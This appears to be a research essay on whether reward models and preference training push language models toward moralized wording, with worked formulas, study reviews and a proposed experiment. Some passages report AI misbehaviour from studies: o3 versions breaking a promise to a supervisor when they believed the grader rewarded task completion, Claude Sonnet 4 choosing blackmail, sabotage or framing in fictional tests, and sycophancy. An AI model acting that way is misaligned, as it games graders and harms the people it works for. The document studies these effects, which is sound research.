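Ratings should fall when raters reject the verdict, when the moral language is too strong for the wrong it describes, or when the question is mainly factual. They should also fall when a length limit forces the writer to drop facts to make room for condemnation, but then raters would be reacting to a worse argument, not showing a bias against moral words.

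The average effect of moral wording depends heavily on who the raters are. Suppose moral wording adds 0.4 points to the ratings of people who agree with the verdict and subtracts 0.6 from the ratings of those who don't. If 60 percent of raters agree, the average effect is zero. If 90 percent agree, it is 0.3, even though the effect within each group is the same. An experiment that finds no average effect in a divided group would therefore be poor evidence that a more like-minded panel is unbiased.

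## How a reward model could learn to favor moral words

A reward model could learn to favor moral words from raters who prefer them, but it could also learn to favor them when its raters don't. A language model might also use more moral words because it has inferred that graders prefer them.

### Raters who like moral words

Reward models commonly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula that gives each answer a score, r. The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

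P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 percent chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88 percent. Developers train the reward model to assign the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

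Suppose a rater's own score for an argument is

r = quality + w × moral density

where w is the credit the rater gives for each extra moral word per 100 words. If w is 0.2 and two equally good arguments have densities of 4 and 7, their scores differ by 0.6. The formula then gives the denser one a 65 percent chance of winning, so raters split about 65 to 35.

Extra moral words can also partly make up for worse reasoning. An argument that is 2 points worse in quality would normally win 12 percent of the time, but it would win 20 percent of the time if it had three more moral words per 100 than its rival.

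Given enough choices like these, a reward model should learn w along with quality. Shapira and colleagues prove a version of this for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. If raters choose according to the formula, and the reward model has unlimited data and flexibility, its scores favor agreement on average exactly when the raters' choices do. The proof does not depend on the trait being agreement.

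The value of 0.2 is only illustrative, and studies of other features of wording suggest it is high. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) looked for words that Meta's Llama model uses more after preference training and related tuning than before. They then made 30 pairs of scientific abstracts, matched for length, with many of these words in one version and few in the other. Participants preferred the version with more of them 52.4 percent of the time.

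In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used a formula of the same form to predict which answer people preferred in each of 15,000 pairs. The formula used 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

The largest figure comes from Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous chatbots. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time, but the positive answers may also have been better in other ways.

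The table converts each result into the value of w that would produce the same split if the two answers differed by three moral words per 100.

| Source | Feature | Share preferring it | Equivalent w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juzek and Ward | Words that Llama favors | 52.4% | 0.03 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Strongest of 23 features | About 56% | 0.08 |
| Arena | Very positive rather than neutral tone | 64% | 0.19 |

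The table doesn't include moral density, so it gives only a rough idea of how much surface features can matter. A w between 0.03 and 0.08 seems a more reasonable guess than 0.2.

### Moral words as a stand-in for quality

A reward model can learn to favor moral words even if raters care only about quality. Suppose careful writers use slightly more moral words because they more often notice that someone has a right or has broken a promise. Suppose also that the reward model measures quality imperfectly. For example, it might not detect whether a tenant's lease limits deductions. The density of moral words then carries some information about the quality that the model misses, so giving it a positive weight improves the model's predictions of raters' choices.

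The size of this weight follows from ordinary linear regression. Let quality have a variance of 1, and let the reward model's reading of it equal true quality plus random error with variance n. Moral density has standard deviation s and a correlation of ρ with quality. If the error is unrelated to quality and density, the best linear prediction of quality gives moral density a weight of

w = nρ / (s(1 + n − ρ²))

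This weight is zero if the reading is perfect (n = 0) or if density is unrelated to quality (ρ = 0). If the reading has any error, the weight is positive whenever careful arguments contain more moral words. The table uses illustrative values of ρ = 0.3 and s = 2.

| Error variance, n | Weight on the reading of quality | Weight on moral density |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
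| 1 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

(The preference formula isn't linear, so a real reward model's weights would be somewhat smaller, but in about the same proportions.)

With n = 1, if two matched rewrites differ by three moral words per 100, the reward model would predict that raters prefer the denser one 56 percent of the time, although the raters would split evenly. The weight helps predict choices between answers like those in the training data, but it becomes misleading when a language model learns to add moral words without taking more care. The correlation that justified the weight then weakens, but the reward model keeps rewarding moral words until developers retrain it on newer answers.

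A feature of an answer can seem to win votes when other differences between the answers are partly responsible. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* describes a study in which people in the UK and US talk to two anonymous models and choose the better one. Across all votes, each one-standard-deviation increase in an answer's sycophancy relative to the other answer was associated with 33 percent higher odds of winning. After researchers adjusted for each model's overall strength, the increase was only 12 percent. Much of the apparent reward for sycophancy therefore came from other differences between the models, and a reward model trained on the unadjusted votes could learn to overvalue sycophancy.

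A reward meant to encourage one quality can also end up favoring specific words. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit of OpenAI's models of mentioning goblins partly to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them. Presumably the words had become a sign of playfulness. A reward meant to encourage careful ethical reasoning could come to favor "dignity" or "violation" in much the same way.

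### How training amplifies the weight

Developers usually don't let a language model chase reward without limit, because it could end up writing strange text that happens to score well. They subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model. Training then aims to maximize

average reward − t × KL

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the trained model's probabilities are from the starting model's, and t is the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/t), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

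If the starting model is equally likely to write either of the two equally good arguments whose scores differ by 0.6, then at t = 1 the trained model writes the denser one 65 percent of the time, as often as raters prefer it. Weakening the penalty amplifies this preference, raising the share to 77 percent at t = 0.5 and more than 99 percent at t = 0.1.

The same calculation works for all the answers that the model might write. Suppose moral density in the starting model's answers roughly follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and is unrelated to quality. Multiplying the curve by exp(w × density / t) gives another bell curve of the same width. Its peak is where the pull from the reward, w/t, equals the pull back toward the old mean, (density − μ)/s². Mean density therefore rises by

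w × s² / t

With w = 0.2 and s = 2, the rise is 1.6 moral words per 100 at t = 0.5 and 8 per 100 at t = 0.1. The table also shows the rise for the two smaller values of w. All its figures are illustrative.

| w | Rise at t = 0.5 | Rise at t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 per 100 | 8 per 100 |
| 0.08 | 0.6 per 100 | 3.2 per 100 |
| 0.03 | 0.2 per 100 | 1.2 per 100 |

The formula assumes that training finds the best solution and that each extra moral word earns the same reward, no matter how many there already are. t must also be in the same units as the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving t.

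These assumptions are least believable where the predicted rise is largest. A rise of 8 is four standard deviations, and only about 1 in 30,000 of the starting model's answers would be that dense. The reward model would have been trained on almost no such answers, so we couldn't be confident that it would still reward extra moral words in them. Shapira and colleagues also show that under strong optimization, a few answers with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction of a change predicted from average rewards.

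If moral density is correlated with quality, it can rise even when moral words are not rewarded. Shapira and colleagues show that when optimization is weak, the average of any trait changes by approximately its covariance with the reward (how much the two vary together), divided by t. With the earlier values of ρ = 0.3 and s = 2, optimizing against a perfect reward model that scored only quality would still raise moral density by about 1.2 words per 100 at t = 0.5, because the more careful arguments contain more moral words. So a model that uses more moral words after training has not necessarily learned to moralize.

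Shapira and colleagues tested whether average rewards predict which way a model's answers shift, using questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer. Publicly available reward models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the user than to corrections on roughly 30 to 40 percent of these questions. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers per question grew, agreement became more common on the questions where the reward favored it and less common on the others. The experiment supports the general mechanism, though it did not involve moral words.

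Later training can strengthen a habit further. OpenAI found many examples of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. Earlier models had written some of those answers, so a word that became more common in one round of training could appear more often in the next round's data.

### A model that learns what its grader wants

Both of these routes require the reward model to give moral words some weight. A language model might also learn the more general strategy of predicting what its grader will rate highly and producing it. If it predicted that people who grade ethical answers like moral seriousness, it might add moral words even to kinds of questions that never appeared in its training.

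In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study of whether models adjust their behavior to what they think a grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One set said that the grader rewards a certain coding style while users prefer the opposite, and the other set reversed the two preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style its documents said the grader rewards, the model is putting the grader ahead of the user.

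The conflict between grader and user is important to the design because a model that learns only that the grader likes a style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please them.

The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Their preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to everyone's wishes.

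The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives figures for a more serious choice, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
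|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it predicted would score well.

Højmark and colleagues did not test moral wording. One of their tasks combined a moral dilemma with a coding problem, but they scored only the style of the code. The evidence that later versions sided more with the grader was also weaker on this task than on some others. The results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, where a grader's wishes are often easy to guess. It is unclear whether a model would learn equally definite expectations about how moral its graders want it to sound.

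If a model did behave this way, its moral wording could vary with who appears to be grading. It might moralize in what looks like an ethics test and write plainly elsewhere. It could also learn that graders dislike preaching, and so avoid moral words even when an argument needs them.

### What would break the chain

A reward model can't learn much about moral words from data with few ethical questions. With the other values used above, a statistician who already knew each answer's quality would need roughly 150 pairs of ethical answers to reliably detect a weight of w = 0.2, and about 3,400 to detect w = 0.04. Many general preference datasets may contain too few such pairs.

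But a reward model trained on few ethical questions may still give some weight to moral words. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reward model's preferences among moral words depend partly on the language model it was built from. A habit can also spread beyond the questions that produced it. OpenAI rewarded the Nerdy style only when the model was instructed to be Nerdy, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions.

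Raters who dislike preaching would make w negative, and training would then reduce moral density. A few strong dislikes can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose 55 percent of raters choose the moralized answer on each of nine questions, but only 10 percent do on a tenth. Moralized answers win slightly more than half of all choices. But to fit these results exactly, a reward model must score the moralized answer about 0.2 points higher on each of the nine questions and 2.2 points lower on the tenth, which makes its average score slightly lower.

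Raters may also like moral words only until the words become conspicuous. In Juzek and Ward's experiment, people preferred the version with more of Llama's favored words 54.5 percent of the time when it did not contain "nuanced", but only 46.6 percent of the time when it did. Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison, and they suggest only tentatively that the word was conspicuous. If raters react to moral words in the same way, and the reward model learns the density at which they start to dislike them, density should stop rising near that point even under a weak penalty.

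Other criteria in the reward can count against moral words. Raters may prefer short or neutral answers, and moral comment often makes an answer longer and less neutral. Sharma and colleagues found that people favored truthful answers as well as answers that agreed with the user. When they used the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two kinds of sycophancy became less common. But one of these, repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, became more common during reinforcement learning with the same reward model. So the effect of competing criteria can depend on the training method as well as the reward.

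A strong quality signal would largely prevent moral words from becoming a stand-in for quality, because there would be little unmeasured quality for them to predict. It is less effective against biased raters. The formula for the rise in density doesn't include quality, so measuring quality better leaves the rise unchanged if w and t stay the same. It helps more if developers instead limit the total distance from the starting model, because improvements in reasoning then use up much of that distance. With w = 0.2 and s = 2, doubling the weight on quality would then cut the rise nearly in half.

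In Prolific's data, raters seem to reward quality more than flattery. After adjustment for model strength, a one-standard-deviation advantage in how well an answer achieved the user's goal raised its odds of winning by 28 percent, compared with 12 percent for sycophancy. But as competing models have become closer in quality, the share of comparisons decided by surface features has grown from 6.6 percent toward 9 percent. Moral words should likewise matter most when two answers are about equally well reasoned, which is probably common when both come from the same model.

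## Whether trained models and automated judges show the pattern

If training on ratings makes language models moralize, trained models should use more moral words than people do, and more than they used before that training. Reward models and model judges should also score a moralized answer higher than a plain one that gives the same reasons. There is decent evidence that one model wrote in more moral terms than people. The evidence that training causes such a difference is weak, and the studies of reward models and judges have mostly measured other preferences, such as how a judge treats a refusal on ethical grounds.

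### Moral words in Claude's arguments

Carrasco-Farré used data from a persuasion study at Anthropic. Participants rated how much they agreed with a claim, read an argument for it, and then rated their agreement again. The 56 claims covered subjects such as police body cameras and lab-grown meat. People wrote some of the arguments, and the language model Claude 3 Opus wrote others, each about 250 words long. The two sets were about equally persuasive.

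Claude's arguments had an average morality score of 12.09, compared with 9.91 for people's, a difference of 22 percent. The score comes from the eMFD, the broad dictionary that includes many ordinary words, so a score of 12 doesn't mean an argument contains 12 words like "wrong" or "duty". The gap is about a third of a standard deviation, estimated from the published confidence interval, so a random argument by Claude would outscore a random human one about 60 percent of the time.

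Carrasco-Farré lists 672 texts by Claude and 522 by people, but each argument seems to appear three times, presumably once for each participant who read it. Every word count in the paper is a multiple of three, and 672 is 56 claims times four sets of instructions times three. That would leave 224 different arguments by Claude and 174 by people. The confidence interval for the gap would then widen from 1.4–2.9 to roughly 0.9–3.5, which still makes a gap of zero very unlikely. A bigger worry is that the score is a total for each argument, so if Claude's arguments were longer, the difference in moral density was smaller than the totals suggest.

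Many of the words Claude favored sound like they come from a policy report. Per argument, it used "dignity" about five times as often as people did and "protect" about two and a half times as often, while people used "love" about four times as often as Claude did. GPT-4's robbery passage, with its "violation" and "autonomy", had a similar tone. "Suffering" is an exception, since it is clearly emotional and Claude used it almost ten times as often as people did. But these words are rare. If each text appears three times, "dignity" occurs only 20 times in Claude's arguments and 3 times in people's, and a single claim that makes the word likely could account for much of the difference.

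Claude used more moral language than people under all four sets of instructions, including one that told it to rely on logical reasoning. This looks like a habit, though perhaps a reasonable one, since many of the claims were about what the law should allow, where moral reasons are relevant. The data include no version of Claude from before its preference training, so the habit could come from RLHF, from its initial training text, or from being told to persuade.

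Carrasco-Farré points out that the extra moral words may have had an effect even though Claude's arguments and people's were equally persuasive. Claude's arguments were also harder to read, at a US school grade level of 13.3 compared with 12.2 for people's, and this may have canceled a benefit from the moral language.

### Thirteen models and six dilemmas

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, tried to trace models' moral language to their training. They gave 13 language models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the Heinz dilemma, in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug that his dying wife needs and he can't afford. The models answered each dilemma three times directly, three times with step-by-step reasoning, and three times in the role of a moral philosopher, which should come to 702 answers.

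Model judges then assigned every answer to one of psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. At the lowest stages, people reason from punishment and self-interest. At the middle stages, they appeal to rules and others' expectations, and at stages 5 and 6, to abstract principles such as universal rights.

The judges placed 86 percent of the answers at stages 5 and 6, where Kasat and colleagues put only about 20 percent of people. Answers averaged stage 5.20 when the models answered directly and 5.61 when they played a philosopher, but the differences among the three ways of asking were not statistically significant. Kasat and colleagues suggest that the models are moral ventriloquists, meaning that they have learned from training how mature moral reasoning sounds without going through the development that normally leads to it.

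Stage scores are a poor way to test this idea because the highest stages are partly defined by moralized vocabulary. If an answer says that all the passengers in a lifeboat have equal dignity, that wording alone is almost enough to place it at a high stage. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that the top stages closely resemble what RLHF rewards, so their argument may be circular.

A related problem is that the judges, versions of GPT-4, Claude and Llama, had all been through RLHF themselves. Kasat and colleagues accept that such judges may respond to high-minded rhetoric, though they take some reassurance from how closely the judges' average stages agreed (5.42, 5.47 and 5.35). But three judges with similar training could all overrate elevated language, and they would then agree closely while making the same mistake. Human graders would be a better check, and Kasat and colleagues recommend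 using them.

All six dilemmas also call for moral evaluation, so a model that answers a question about a lifeboat in terms of rights isn't moralizing. Questions with little moral content, such as how to word an email about a missed deadline, would better show whether models moralize.

### Whether training is the cause

The best evidence that training plays a role comes from the models' vocabulary. Kasat and colleagues compared answers using a method that gives more weight to words frequent in one text and rare in others. They found that RLHF models of all sizes used a wider range of terms for rights, dignity and fairness than models tuned for coding.

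This comparison depends heavily on one coding model, Qwen3-30B Coder. Its answers may have had a narrower moral vocabulary partly because they were shorter. Coding-tuned answers averaged 198 words, compared with 241 for general RLHF answers, and a longer text has room for more distinct words.

Kasat and colleagues treat the coding model as a partial control. They say it had less moral training than general-purpose models, and that it had lower stage scores and sparser moral vocabulary. Their figures don't support the claim about stage scores. The coding model averaged 5.33, higher than six of the other twelve models. One of those six was Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model from the same family and of about the same size, which had the lowest average at 5.00.

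Across all the models, training type had no significant main effect on stage (p = 0.065), but a p-value that close to the usual threshold is hardly evidence that training makes no difference. The effect does look small, since the reported statistics imply that training type explained only about 2 percent of the variation in stage after accounting for model size.

Even that calculation is shaky, because it treats 18 observations from each model as independent. The relevant sample for comparing types of training is the 13 models, just as it was the ten pairs of passages in the 2024 Moral Turing Test. The result also concerns stages rather than moral words, so it doesn't show whether RLHF widened the models' vocabulary.

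A better comparison would use the same model before and after preference training, as Juzek and Ward did to find the words that Llama had come to overuse. Kasat and colleagues have no category for models without such training. They describe their conclusion about the training's effects as an inference from correlations rather than proof of causation, which seems right.

They also report that some models gave reasons at stages 5 and 6 but chose actions that fit stages 3 and 4. The mismatch was largest in three mid-tier models (GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B) and smallest in two large models trained for reasoning. In most models, reasons and choices broadly matched.

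A mismatch between a model's reasons and its choices would be good evidence that its moral language is empty. But Kohlberg's stages describe people's reasons, so it is questionable whether a choice can have a stage. Someone could say that Heinz should steal the drug because he would be lonely without his wife, or because a life matters more than property, and the choice would be the same. A model's advice not to steal may rest on a principled reason for respecting property, even if most people who give that advice are just following a rule. An answer that calls every life inviolable but recommends throwing a passenger out of the lifeboat would be a clearer contradiction.

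### Reward models and one-word answers

Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models that anyone can download, all built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They gave each model a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as the answer. They could then rank all the tokens by score.

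The study used 54 prompts, half about the best thing and half about the worst. It then checked where the words from two psychological dictionaries ranked. One dictionary sorts words into agency (individual achievement) and communion (relationships with others). The other was the Moral Foundations Dictionary 2.0.

When the prompt asked for something good, Llama-based reward models ranked words such as "success" and "skills" higher than Gemma-based ones did, and words such as "love" and "friends" lower. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Among the moral categories, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and words for care, loyalty and sanctity lower.

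The Gemma and Llama language models showed the same split between agency and communion before they were trained as reward models. The split persisted when reward models built on the two families were trained on identical preference data. So if a reward model favors "compassion", its developers can't conclude that their raters do.

For some moral categories, the differences between models had the same direction whether the prompt asked for the greatest or the worst thing. Gemma-based models ranked loyalty words higher than Llama-based ones in both cases. But the dictionary's loyalty category also includes vices such as betrayal, so a reward model could sensibly rank "loyalty" high as the greatest thing and "betrayal" high as the worst. The pattern therefore does not establish that the models score the words highly regardless of what they are used to say.

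The experiment doesn't show that reward models favor moralized arguments over plain ones. It compares one kind of value word with another, so it can show that Gemma-based models favor care words more than Llama-based models do, but not whether either favors them over neutral words. Also, when the whole answer is "compassion", the word is the answer's only content, whereas in an answer about the tenant's deposit it might add nothing to the reasons already given. The same kind of scoring could be adapted to test for a preference for moralized arguments, but it would need full arguments.

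### Emotional wording and model verdicts

A model judge might also respond to emotional words. Saim and Jiang (2026) tested something close to this in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* They took 4,678 short descriptions of disputed behavior, such as buying a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter, from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they acted badly. GPT-5.1 then wrote two new versions of each description, one giving the narrator a positive emotion and the other a negative one. The additions were brief, such as "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse" at the start.

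Seven models rated how acceptable the behavior was on a scale from 1 to 7, and four people rated 100 of the cases. The table shows the average change in rating from the original version, and the gap between the positive and negative versions. The gap is more useful because it cancels out any effect of adding a phrase about emotion.

| Rater | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
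| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 2.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 1.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 0.67 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 0.05 |
| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 | −0.05 |

The two smallest models were easily swayed, but GPT-5.1 changed its ratings only slightly, and Gemini 3 Flash was about as steady as the average of the four people. Saim and Jiang conclude that current models respond to emotion in a way that people don't. That seems too strong for the better models, and four people are too few to establish how people respond. The four people's individual gaps ran from −0.77 to +0.57, and GPT-5.1's gap of 0.36 is well within that range.

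Saim and Jiang also used 1,008 statements about what someone deserves, arranged in sets of four that differ by only a few words, with two reasonable and two unreasonable statements in each set. For example, it is reasonable to expect dinner from a boyfriend on an anniversary but not after cheating on him. A model with an added emotion rated the unreasonable statements higher on average than the reasonable ones in up to 20 percent of the sets. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 3 or 4 percent.

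They also report that emotion narrowed the gap between reasonable and unreasonable statements in 18 to 58 percent of the sets, depending on the model and the emotion. Random changes in the ratings would narrow the gap about as often as they widened it, so these percentages are less worrying than they may seem.

Responding to the emotions was not clearly a mistake. Some of the added phrases, such as "Out of anger", gave a motive, and motives can affect whether an act is acceptable. Remorse raised acceptability on average and relief could lower it, so the models were not simply rewarding pleasant words and penalizing unpleasant ones. Saim and Jiang suggest that the models treated remorse as a sign that the narrator recognized the wrong, which a thoughtful person might also do.

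The study is only indirect evidence about model judges, because the emotion was in the description of the act rather than in an argument about it. The result would carry over only if words like "cruel" in an argument made the judge see the act as worse, and the judge then scored the argument higher because it had come to agree with the verdict. The first of these effects already looks small in the strongest models tested.

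### How users and model judges treat ethical refusals

In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) compared model judges with users on real conversations from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. Users had already voted on 49,938 pairs of answers to single questions, and Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B choose between the same answers.

A classifier with 88 percent accuracy sorted the answers into five types. In an ethical refusal, the model declines because the request may be harmful or improper, while in a technical refusal it says it lacks some ability, such as access to current news. In an answer with an ethical disclaimer, the model raises a moral or legal concern but still does at least part of what the user asked. The other two types are technical disclaimers and ordinary answers.

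Ethical refusals won 8 percent of comparisons judged by users, 31 percent of those judged by GPT-4o and 27 percent of those judged by Llama 3. These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference between users and models, because users declared far more ties. The table instead gives win rates that exclude ties, calculated from Pasch's rounded percentages.

| Type of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
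|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 53% | 50% | 50% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |

The model judges judged ethical refusals clearly more favorably than users did, but technical refusals only slightly more favorably. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that model judges reward an ethical stance. Pasch suggests that the judges learned in training to treat ethical refusals as responsible behavior.

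But the row for ethical disclaimers is more relevant to moralizing, because an answer that helps the user and adds an ethical caution is much closer to a moralized answer than a refusal is. After adjusting for length, similarity to the question and the type of the competing answer, Pasch found that an ethical disclaimer lowered the chance of winning by about 6 percentage points with users, 5 with GPT-4o and 11 with Llama 3. An answer that was one standard deviation longer was more likely to win by 11, 6 and 14 points respectively. If GPT-4o generally favored answers with moral comment, these results should have shown it.

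The preference for ethical refusals may therefore have little to do with their wording. When a user asks for something harmful, the competing answer may provide it, and a judge may prefer the refusal for that reason.

Another difference is that the Arena users had written the questions themselves, so a refusal denied them something they wanted, while the judges had no stake in the answer. People who had not asked the questions might well agree with the judges. Until someone collects their votes, it is hard to tell whether the gap between users and judges reflects a bias in model judges or just the ordinary difference between people who asked a question and those who did not.

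*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025), an earlier analysis of the users' votes, found that people minded ethical refusals less when the request was highly sensitive, for example because it involved something illegal. They also responded better to refusals that were detailed and addressed the particular request. In a separate user study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), direct refusals produced the most negative reactions and partial help the least negative. People thus seem to object mainly to curt replies and getting no help, rather than to hearing reasons, since the more detailed refusals did better. However, those reasons need not be moral ones, so these results don't show how people feel about being lectured.

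Emotional wording may even lower an answer's score. Earlier research that Pasch cites found that model judges tend to favor emotionally neutral responses, as well as longer and more confident ones. Such a judge might score an answer that calls keeping the deposit "a violation of the tenant's rights" higher than one that calls it "heartless", even if the judge had no bias toward moral words as such.

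### When ethical explanations change conduct

If trained models do use more moral language, that language may be connected to how they behave. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report experiments at Anthropic in which training on ethical explanations changed what a model did. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that tempted it to reach a goal by unethical means, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Before the training, it did so 22 percent of the time.

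The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and resisted it. This reduced the rate of misbehavior only to 15 percent. They then generated new examples with added instructions that led the AI to discuss its values and ethics more openly, and removed those instructions before training. The best version brought the rate down to about 3 percent. The AI behaved well in both sets of examples, so the improvement apparently came from the discussion of values and ethics.

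The most efficient training data consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI, which faced no temptation itself, gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of the temptation examples, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment of its behavior. If the model had learned only to sound ethical when giving advice, it probably would not have stopped blackmailing people.

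But moral language alone was probably not enough. In the last step of writing the advice, Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Training on the unrevised answers left the rate of bad behavior at 19 percent, barely lower than with no training, while training on the revised answers reduced it to about 1 percent. The unrevised answers were already ethical advice written under instructions to follow the constitution, so they presumably contained plenty of moral words. The revision may have given the answers better reasons, but it could also have made them more moralized. Kutasov and colleagues didn't measure moral density, and separating the two explanations would require versions of the advice that give the same reasons with more or fewer moral words.

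One comparison by Kutasov and colleagues suggests that reward models can be poor judges of ethical conduct. They selected temptation examples for training in two ways, keeping either those that a model judge approved or those that scored well with the reward model Anthropic used for RLHF. Selecting with the reward model gave worse results. They think this reward model was poorly calibrated about how an AI should behave in such situations. A reward model with that weakness may be more likely to reward stand-ins for good conduct, and moral vocabulary could be one of them.

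## How to test for the effect

A direct test needs arguments that differ only in moral wording, and it works best if some contain a flaw that a careful rater should notice. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on five other features of language models' answers: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. They changed one feature at a time and compared people's choices with those of reward models and model judges. Most of their method carries over to moral wording.

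### Four versions of each argument

The researcher needs to know each argument's strengths and flaws before anyone rates it. Suppose raters are asked whether it would be wrong for a landlord to keep a tenant's deposit after a pipe burst in the flat, when the lease allows deductions only for damage caused by the tenant. The researcher writes one answer with a good reason and one with an irrelevant reason, then makes two versions of each, one with a plain ending and one with a moralized ending.

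| | Plain | Moralized |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | The lease allows deductions only for damage by the tenant, and a burst pipe caused this damage. So, to answer the question, keeping the money would be wrong. | The lease allows deductions only for damage by the tenant, and a burst pipe caused this damage. Keeping the money would be wrong, morally wrong, and profoundly wrong. |
| Flawed | The landlord owns three other buildings, and the tenant has lived in this one for seven years. So, to answer the question, keeping the money would be wrong. | The landlord owns three other buildings, and the tenant has lived in this one for seven years. Keeping the money would be wrong, morally wrong, and profoundly wrong. |

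All four versions have 28 words and the same verdict. The plain ones each contain one moral word and the moralized ones four, or 3.6 and 14.3 per 100 words. A real experiment would use longer arguments, a smaller difference between those rates, and a wider range of flaws, such as circular reasoning, a premise that contradicts the question, or no mention of someone the decision affects. Planting the flaws is safer than collecting arguments that experts consider weak, because wording may have influenced the experts too.

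Crossing wording with soundness lets the researcher set a moralized bad argument against a plain good one. The table shows what to expect if raters choose the flawed argument 20 percent of the time when both are plain. In the third column, moral wording makes any argument a 55 percent favorite over its plain twin. In the fourth, it makes a flawed argument a 60 percent favorite but does nothing for a sound one. (The figures follow from the Bradley-Terry formula.)

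| Choice | Wording has no effect | It helps every argument | It helps only flawed arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound moralized over sound plain | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| Flawed moralized over flawed plain | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| Flawed plain over sound plain | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Flawed moralized over sound plain | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Flawed plain over sound moralized | 20% | 17% | 20% |

Averaging the first two rows would give 55 percent in both of the last two columns, so the experiment couldn't distinguish a general preference for moral words from a failure to notice bad reasoning. The fourth row matters most for training, because a reward model trained on those choices would learn to score the worse argument higher.

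### Why both versions should be rewrites

A language model can produce many pairs by moralizing existing plain arguments, but it usually changes more than the instruction asks for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed in *RATE* how badly these extra changes can mislead. They took film reviews that began with a vowel and added typos to 30 percent of the words, then tried to measure whether starting with a vowel, which presumably doesn't matter, affects a reward model's scores.

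One review that began with a vowel and contained typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two scores would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again. This second rewrite also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero.

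For a plain original y, the same procedure estimates the effect of moral wording as

δ = R(Re(y, moralized)) − R(Re(Re(y, moralized), plain))

where R is the score and Re(y, moralized) is y rewritten in moralized form. Both texts in the comparison have been through the rewriter, so its habits should mostly cancel. The method is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

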